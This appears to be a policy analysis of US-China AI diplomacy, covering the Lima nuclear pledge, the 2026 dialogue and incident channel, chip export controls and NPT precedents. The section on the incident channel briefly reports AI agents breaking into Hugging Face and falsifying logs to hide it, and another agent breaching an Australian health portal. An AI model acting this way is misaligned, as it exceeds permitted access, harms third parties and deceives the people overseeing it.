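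Even a very accurate warning system could mislead a leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a tense day is 1 in 10,000, and that the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand days without an attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9%, because false alarms are about ten times as common as correct ones. A leader who has heard that the system is 99% accurate might easily think an attack is very likely, and would have little time to check, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. If the leader launched, a human would have controlled the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but the decision would probably have been wrong.

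This matters more as countries come to rely on warning systems. The Pentagon says that China, which traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear strike before responding, is moving towards a posture that could let it launch as soon as it detected incoming missiles.

The sentence doesn't define human control either. Human control might mean that a leader weighs the evidence and chooses freely, or that an officer has thirty seconds to cancel a launch a computer has recommended. The sentence also provides no way to check compliance. Neither government would let the other examine its nuclear command systems, and a visitor who did get in could see a person at a console but not how much that person relied on the software.

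The statement also has no legal force. Biden and Xi did not sign a treaty, and either country can drop the policy without telling the other. The word "maintain" suggests that both governments thought they already had human control and were promising to keep it. The United States had made a similar promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the new commitment required almost no change in US policy.

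A government's promise to do what it would do anyway can still be useful if the other side wasn't sure it would. Each government can now quote the other's public statement back to it in a crisis or a negotiation. The benefit is modest, and it is hard to tell how much either military believes the statement.

### Two of nine nuclear-armed states

Britain and France, two of the other seven nuclear-armed states, had made a promise before Lima. In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they joined the United States in promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. China later declined essentially the same language in Seoul. The United States therefore has a broader commitment from two allies whose weapons it doesn't fear than from China.

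Russia is the most important absentee because it has the largest stockpile. Sullivan says it opposed similar language elsewhere. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, Perimeter leaves the final decision to a few officers in a bunker, so it might comply with the letter of the Lima sentence. North Korea might not comply, because its 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't say how much of that process would be left to machines.

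In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which covers much more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. Assembly resolutions are open to all nine nuclear-armed states, but they can't bind any of them, and the vote on this one was divided.

How much the United States and China need the other seven depends on why a government would automate. If a government distrusts machines and would keep humans in charge whatever others did, it needs no agreement. If it would automate only because it feared its rival was doing so, a promise from that rival would help, provided the government believed it. In either case, the United States and China would be enough on their own.

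The United States watches Russia as well as China. If Russia automated part of its launch process to respond faster, American commanders might want to shorten their own procedures, and China might react to the American change. Beijing and Washington could both have been sincere in Lima and still end up relying on machines. The smallest coalition that could maintain the pledge under this kind of pressure probably has three members, with Russia as the third.

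The pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control still has some value without Russia. A Chinese missile launched by mistake would be a catastrophe for the United States regardless of Russian policy, so anything that makes such a launch less likely helps. A cap on AI training is different, because one outsider can undo everyone else's restraint.

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin could have extended the Lima pledge to Russia, the country with the most warheads, at their three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They issued a short four-point declaration, given in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The last point repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI, and it isn't known whether anyone proposed adding the one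 line needed to extend the pledge.

Chinese observers don't expect much from three-way nuclear negotiations, which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls neither fair nor realistic at this stage because China has far fewer weapons than the other two countries. That is a reasonable objection to equal limits on warheads, but a much weaker one to a promise about human control, which a country with 600 warheads can make as easily as one with 5,000.

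### How the talks lapsed and resumed

The Geneva channel ended with Biden's presidency, and so did the State Department envoy's position. The Asia Society briefing attributes this mainly to staffing. The diplomats who ran the talks had neither the technical ability to assess frontier models nor any authority over them, so no permanent agency had a reason to keep the talks going after they left.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce in their trade war, but they reached no agreement on AI. In June 2026 Asia Society still called the Lima sentence "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date".

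By China's account, Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Two days earlier, the White House had published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). According to Asia Society, Washington had still issued no statement of its own on the AI dialogue by June.

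Only China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. The United States wasn't denying the agreement, as Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had spoken publicly about the protocol on non-state actors. Asia Society sees the lack of a formal American announcement as an early sign that the American side was less prepared. Trump may also have preferred to talk about soybeans and aircraft than about cooperating with China on a technology he wants to dominate.

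In July, officials were planning AI talks for September, which would be the first of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese and US teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due in the United States. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States. All three are trade negotiators. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in only one short sentence at the end.

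The summit in Washington produced the first new commitments since Lima. Late on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. It said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Beijing's spokesman continued to call the talks an AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other.

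### What the incident channel would need

Even the easiest goal for a two-party deal, an exchange of warnings about accidents, takes more than a telephone line.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

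The threshold makes a big difference. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

An incident from 2026 shows how far apart these standards are. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing, while Chan's might have allowed it to say nothing, since no hospital closed and the target was an American company. A low threshold could, however, produce so many alerts that the serious ones would be easy to miss.

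Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel looks more useful for accidents. A government that had ordered an attack would be very unlikely to announce it, but one that had not might use the channel to say so. The government receiving that message might reasonably suspect that "our model escaped" was a cover story.

Sending a truthful warning also has a downside for the sender, because it reveals to a rival what an unreleased model can do and how it got past its developer's safeguards. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. But a warning that left out everything sensitive might not give the other side enough detail to defend itself.

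China has also refused to talk when hotlines were most needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. It had already cut off senior military talks in 2022. A channel staffed by technicians might do better, since a call between two engineers comparing log files would attract less political attention than one between ministers.

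Neither country has an obvious office to put in charge. In the United States, most of the expertise in testing frontier models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI can't give companies orders, and its agreements with the leading laboratories are voluntary. Asia Society reports that the White House forced out CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

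An executive order that month created a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of new models. It encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they can refuse. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence and plenty of technical skill, but Beijing probably would not want an American spy agency as its main safety contact. Bessent leads the talks with China, but he has a small staff and the Treasury has rarely dealt with AI.

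China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, industry ministry, security services and armed forces all have some responsibility for AI, and Asia Society finds no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. An American official with an urgent warning might therefore reach someone who could not understand it or had no power to act on it.

The Super Intelligence Dialogue also leaves out other countries harmed by AI incidents. In 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If the dialogue were the only arrangement for reporting such incidents, no one would have been required to tell the Australian government.

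### November 2026: Bessent's speech and Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also confirmed the alert channel and warned against illusions about their differences.

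A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Their governments described the result differently. The Chinese account, from Xinhua, quotes or paraphrases Xi as saying that the two countries should do more together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The passage, as relayed by Global Times (2026), does not mention the armed forces.

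Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". His full remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same interview he alleged that Chinese AI models were used in cyberattacks, and said keeping the American lead was the best defence.

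Trump also told reporters that day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. Global Times reports that he also described the United States and China as the only leading players in the field, which is the premise of the two-power view.

If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima sentence. A nuclear strike is a major military action, so the new commitment would include the old one and also cover conventional attacks. On military AI in general, Biden and Xi had said in 2024 only that countries should develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

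Bessent's wording is also looser than that of the Lima statement, which called for human "control". He spoke of humans being "involved", which could mean only that a person presses a button to confirm a machine's choice. He also used two standards, one for "any" military decision and one for "major" operations. The first can't be meant literally, because American warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles when a human would be too slow. The second leaves each side to decide what counts as major, and a drone swarm attack on a single ship or a cyberattack on a port might not qualify.

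The Shenzhen commitment is also weaker in form. The Lima commitment appeared in official accounts from both sides, while the evidence for the Shenzhen one is what an American minister said on television. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that, as of 20 November, the United States had not yet published its own account of the talks. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

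Lack of time probably doesn't explain the lack of a text. That same day in Shenzhen, the two governments agreed on a written declaration with Russia. Beijing and Washington published it under different titles, and the White House's, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), puts the United States first. If they had agreed on a sentence about military AI, they could presumably have written it down too.

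| Meeting | American account of the AI outcome | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Busan, October 2025 | No agreement | No agreement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal statement by June | A government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An AI dialogue |
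| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" (spoken remarks) | More cooperation on AI safety, with AI under human control |

The White House had promised that the dialogue would meet by November, but it isn't clear whether it did. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the governments may count that as the meeting. AI officials don't seem to have held a separate session by the end of the month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

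### Whether this is near the limit

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, doubts that the two countries can go much further. According to VOA, he said at a panel after the September summit that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. He reasons that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits that might decide the race. McGuire still sees some value in talking, because it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

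Others think small agreements can lead to larger ones. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years, with technical exchanges between experts, political oversight and a few narrow measures on risks that both sides already recognise. It suggests starting with the risk that AI might help people build biological or nuclear weapons, since neither government wants third parties to get that help. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, so the American side would at least have something to exchange.

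The Cold War supports the more hopeful view up to a point. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and agreed to their first limits on strategic missiles nine years later. But they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before the hotline opened, and missiles changed less in those nine years than AI changes in one.

A more recent case is less encouraging. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also created a regular dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline. Chinese hacking of American companies seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and the dialogue had lapsed. Like the 2026 deal, the 2015 agreement was between the United States and China, covered a similar subject and used much the same mechanisms, but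 it was more specific about what each side must not do.

McGuire's claim is also hard to test because what the two countries can agree on seems to change quickly. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because the United States might lose its lead, but eight weeks later he was promising joint ones. KJZZ links the shift to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. A worse accident might lead both leaders to accept limits that seem impossible today.

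The change could also go the other way. Trump told the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", and he has two years left in office. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg after the summit that the meeting would not change America's basic decision to compete with China. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, the United States might sign agreements on incidents and nuclear weapons for years without getting any closer to a cap on training.

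On balance, the record so far fits McGuire's view better. In the two years after Lima, the governments added a dialogue that may not have met, a channel with no public rules, and an understanding on military AI that only one of them has described. None of these requires either country to give up anything it was planning to do with AI. The Shenzhen understanding could become an exception, but only if Beijing confirms that it agreed to a limit. Both armed forces are developing autonomous weapons, so a real limit would affect them.

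## Whether Washington and Beijing can bring in the states they leave out

A government may follow an agreement it never signed if a stronger government can make the consequences of refusing serious enough. If the United States and China can put that kind of pressure on the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, those countries don't need to be members. Otherwise, a coalition of two is too small for any goal that depends on controlling supply. Most of the evidence comes from Washington's years of pressing its allies to restrict sales to China. The two governments have not yet tried applying such pressure together.

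### How American law reaches a foreign factory

Washington's main tool is a set of foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Each rule covers particular goods and buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

Suppose a Chinese company orders AI processors from a fab in South Korea. Before shipping them, the fab has to work through four questions.

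1. Did American technology help to make the processors? The link can be direct, for instance through American design software. It can also run through the factory, if the plant or a "major component" of it is itself a product of American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) treats any equipment involved in any stage of production as essential, including testing equipment, so a single machine may be enough.

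2. Do the rules cover this product and this buyer? In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency explains that each rule applies only to certain combinations of goods, destinations, users and uses. The same processor might be free to go to Spain but not to China.

3. Does the sale need a licence? Goods can fall under American law without needing one, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export control rules on foreign made goods to be amended* points out.

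4. If it does, will BIS grant the licence? A company that ships without one risks fines and the loss of American tools, software and spare parts.

The United States claims authority over processors that might contain nothing American and never pass through the country. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". The claim is effective because few advanced fabs could keep running without American equipment.

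The clearest demonstration came in 2020, when BIS extended the rule to chips made abroad for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and ended shipments in September, although Huawei was one of its largest customers and Taiwan's government had not told it to stop. This is about as close as export controls get to commanding a foreign company, and the United States did not need Taiwan's agreement to do it.

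In December 2024 BIS extended the approach to chipmaking machines. A machine made abroad could now fall under American law because it contained a chip that nobody could have produced without American technology. BIS also told exporters to treat a chip inside such a machine as a warning sign. Mondaq concludes that the change affects virtually all the world's chipmaking equipment.

Allies have refused to obey this kind of rule before. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan banned European companies from using American technology to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver it anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. The United States claimed broad legal authority then too, but the European governments wanted the pipeline and were willing to protect companies that defied Washington.

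### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict their machines

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a customer in China. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law allowed this if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but, as Reuters reported in January 2020, an audit found that they did not. So Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and officials showed Rutte intelligence on the risks when he visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch did not renew the licence, and ASML never delivered the machine.

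The next round was about older DUV equipment. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) pointed out that the controls were unilateral and that their long-term effect would depend on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones. American toolmakers worried that Dutch and Japanese rivals would take their Chinese customers.

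The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. Japan's licensing requirements for 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July, and the Dutch requirement for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines followed on 1 September. Neither government named China in its rules, and both kept the power to approve individual sales.

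The Dutch controls had large gaps. They left out two older immersion machines that could still help make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over shipments of those machines to advanced Chinese fabs by cutting its American-content threshold for such shipments from 25% to zero. The Dutch took over the licensing of both models only in September 2024. In the meantime Chinese companies bought what they could, and China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024. ASML also kept servicing machines already in China, although American officials wanted the Dutch to restrict that servicing.

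Partner countries also influenced American controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* interprets part of the October 2023 rule as an American attempt to catch up with Japanese and Dutch restrictions. In September 2024 the United States added controls to match some that its partners had already adopted, according to Expeditors' *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024).

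Washington made its most important concession in December 2024, when it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the new rule on foreign-made machines because they had suitable controls of their own. The rule still applied to South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. In effect, an ally could adopt its own restrictions or be subject to American ones. The Netherlands extended its controls again in April 2025 to cover more measuring and inspection equipment.

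Washington seems to have relied more on bargaining than on command, though the threat of command made agreement easier. TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer within months, but the Dutch government took more than five years to move from the EUV licence to controls on DUV. Companies seem to comply faster than governments reach agreements. The earlier estimates of how likely allies are to follow Washington don't account for this delay, which would defeat a six-month pause.

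The Dutch and Japanese governments also had their own security worries about China, which would not give them a reason to support a US–China cap. But the system for controlling these exports now exists, so a second request could take less time than the one made in 2018.

China can apply similar pressure. In August 2023, shortly after Japan's controls began, it put licensing requirements on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025 it announced its own rule covering foreign-made goods if certain Chinese rare-earth materials made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Beijing suspended the rule a month later as part of the trade truce. If the two powers worked together, a company that ignored their agreement could lose both American tools and Chinese materials. Few chipmakers would survive that for long, which is a serious reason to think the two countries may be enough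 to control supply.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which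 quotes the rule's main provisions, calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

The rule makes suppliers do much of the enforcement. A company selling chips has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can clear up the doubt. This is close to the bank-style identity checks that ChinaTalk argued for.

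BIS's remote-access rule also covers chips sold abroad long ago. A foreign data centre that starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company above the threshold needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence to continue, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

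Other provisions treat countries differently. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. It warns of immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, because foundries may now need a licence to deliver their chips, while designers in Taiwan and many allied countries can qualify for easier treatment.

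The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce could use import restrictions and blacklisting against countries that tolerate evasion. Some governments may already be adjusting. In the week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

It is too early to know whether the rule will work, and it may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because no goods, software or technology changed hands. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. The rule also appears not to cover data centres in the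 United States, so a Chinese company that could no longer rent chips in Johor might still be able to rent them in Virginia.

A government enforcing a worldwide training cap would want much the same system, but with a far lower threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over five weeks. The draft treaty requires monitoring of anything above 16 H100s, which is almost fifty times as strict. The American checks would also have to include French, Indian and American customers, whom the rule doesn't cover.

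Using these controls to hold other countries to a deal with Beijing would also be politically awkward, because Washington built them to hold back China. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to new US AI chip restrictions and threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

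Beijing might ask Washington to drop the rule as a condition of an agreement, even though the agreement would need a very similar rule. Beijing would also have to explain to its partners why long-arm jurisdiction was acceptable once China helped exercise it.

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the rule, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm atmosphere there. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting of the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side of the AI talks with China. The American official negotiating a joint policy towards third countries would therefore be the one who has just tried to cut China off from their data centres.

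### Rival groupings

Both governments are also recruiting partners, mostly against each other. The United States launched Pax Silica, its grouping on AI and chip supply chains, in December 2025. It had 24 signatories by early September 2026, according to Brookings, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined only in late June, after France initially opposed joining. Also in June, 35 countries signed a looser American declaration on the opportunities of AI.

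China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began work in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica. If no other country did both, the two groupings together have 52 members, counting the EU as one.

Washington may try to stop countries from doing what Kazakhstan did. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI declaration. In it, officials describe Pax Silica as a commitment that countries can't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not mention China by name. It is undated, Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it, and the department declined to comment, so it is evidence only of what some officials want.

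These groupings could help a joint deal by giving each power an organised set of followers. Pax Silica already includes South Korea, Japan and, through the EU, the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Washington could put an agreed text to them all at once instead of negotiating with each separately. China's organisation might reach governments that would reject the same text if it came from Washington.

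But countries mostly join these groups to get something. Pax Silica offers cooperation on chips, minerals and energy, while a cap on training would require members to accept fewer chips or sell fewer. A government that joined Pax Silica might not follow Washington into a cap. Membership in China's organisation is probably an even weaker sign that a country would accept one, since many countries may see it mainly as a way to get cheap technology.

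An exclusive bloc could also obstruct a joint deal. If the State Department adopted the position in the draft, a new body open to members of both groupings might look like a duplicative initiative. A country that had turned down Chinese offers in order to keep Washington's favour could reasonably feel cheated if the United States then made its own arrangement with Beijing. The blocs therefore seem useful to a joint deal only if the United States and China each tell their members that they may cooperate with the other side.

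For now, members of the American bloc are keeping their options open. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who wants "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". The EU is promoting digital sovereignty, meaning more control over its own technology. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, calls that idea "backward and counterproductive".

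### The case against rule by two

Middle powers, which have significant economies or technology but far less influence than the United States or China, object partly because they have seen how suddenly superpower policy can change. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Brookings uses this case to argue that a country can keep its formal sovereignty and still lose practical control of systems that its hospitals and industries need.

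The summits added to these doubts. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US Commerce Department reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies. ORF Middle East, part of India's Observer Research Foundation, pointed out that India, the Gulf states and several Southeast Asian countries had spent the previous 18 months aligning their AI plans with Washington, assuming it would keep advanced chips from China. It said they might now wonder what they had gained. Six months later Washington tightened its controls on China again, and this time some of the same countries needed licences.

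ORF Middle East also notes that Bessent justified the talks with China by saying "we are in the lead". If American interest in cooperation depends on being ahead, other countries would be relying on an arrangement that might end if China caught up. The institute wants India and the Gulf states to build a third pole in AI before the relationship between Washington and Beijing hardens.

Brookings is more cautious and wants middle powers to work inside Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's and to build separate capacity in other areas, such as cloud services and industrial AI. It expects even this to provoke the United States, which could attach conditions to chip licences or use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part.

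Fairness is another problem. If Washington and Beijing capped training at today's level, they would also freeze today's ranking. American and Chinese companies would keep the best models, and everyone else would promise not to catch up. A middle power might accept this if it believed the danger was real and the leaders had stopped too, but it would have less reason to accept limits if the two were still racing.

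The middle powers may still be unable to refuse a two-power deal. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could probably stop it by withholding them. Governments that dislike being dependent also still seek American help. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila and pressed for closer cooperation on AI. The middle powers are more likely to comply slowly and partially with a deal, as the Dutch did over DUV machines, than to defy it openly.

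Schemes that rank countries can collapse quickly, as an earlier American one did. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners would have nearly unrestricted access to American chips, countries under arms embargoes would have none, and everyone else would face national limits. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists Poland, India and Israel in the middle tier, although Poland is a NATO ally. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

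### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best historical test, because two rivals wrote most of it and nearly every other state eventually joined. Supporters of a US–China deal often cite the treaty, but its details support their case less than its outcome does.

The United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft nuclear nonproliferation treaty in 1965, Washington to a disarmament committee of 18 countries in Geneva and Moscow to the UN General Assembly. They could not agree for more than a year, largely because Washington was considering a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and run jointly with allies, including West Germany. Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed it. The United States gave up the plan, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts.

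Even then, the section on inspections was blank. The non-nuclear members of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, did not want international inspectors to replace their own, and Washington could not simply overrule them. Other countries used the next ten months to change the text.

| Subject | US–Soviet draft, August 1967 | Final treaty, 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | A hope in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, India and other non-aligned states |
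| Inspections | Blank | IAEA inspections, which states can arrange as a group | Euratom members |
| Civilian nuclear technology | A right to develop and use it | Also a duty on those able to help others | Mexico and other developing countries |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, followed by a vote on extension | Italy and other US allies |

The superpowers had to bargain, and they made these changes to get other states to join. They kept what mattered most to them, since the treaty still let them have nuclear weapons and forbade almost everyone else to acquire them. But they also gave other parties more power than MIRI's draft does. An amendment to the NPT needs the support of a majority of all parties, including every member of the IAEA's governing board, while under MIRI's draft the United States and China could change the treaty for everyone.

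The UN General Assembly endorsed the final text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty came into force in 1970, but countries with advanced nuclear industries were slow to ratify it. West Germany did so in 1975 and Japan in 1976. South Korea ratified it in 1975 under American pressure and the next year cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Washington could make an ally that depended on its troops give up a weapons option, but that also took years.

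France and China, both nuclear-armed, stayed out for much longer, joining in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. France had left its seat on the Geneva committee empty, and China had no seat. France said from the start that it would behave as if it were a party. China made no such promise, so it could weaken the treaty without breaking its word, and by most accounts it did so in the early 1980s by giving Pakistan substantial help with its bomb.

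India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. India objected mainly that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that couldn't. Middle powers could object to an AI cap for the same reason if it preserved an American and Chinese lead.

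The NPT still counts as a success by many standards. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and today nine do. It's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the treaty, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries. A few holdouts did not make everyone else's restraint worthless. India's weapons, for example, mainly endanger its neighbours. A halt to superintelligence might fail with even one holdout, so near-universal membership like the NPT's, which took decades to reach, might not be enough.

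Most countries gave up little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. They would also give up little under a loose AI cap, so Washington and Beijing could probably get them to join one quickly. A strict cap would require them to give up more, and the two powers would probably have to offer them much more in return.

The superpowers had written the treaty, but they also needed an agreement with other supplier countries to control nuclear materials. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided and that used heavy water from the United States. The following year the two superpowers began meeting in London with Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan to agree on common export rules. France took part while refusing to join the NPT, and Japan took part before it had ratified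 the treaty. Washington and Beijing could invite the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and, under some suitable name, Taiwan to join a similar suppliers' group without giving any of them a vote on the main treaty.

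## How soon developers elsewhere could catch up

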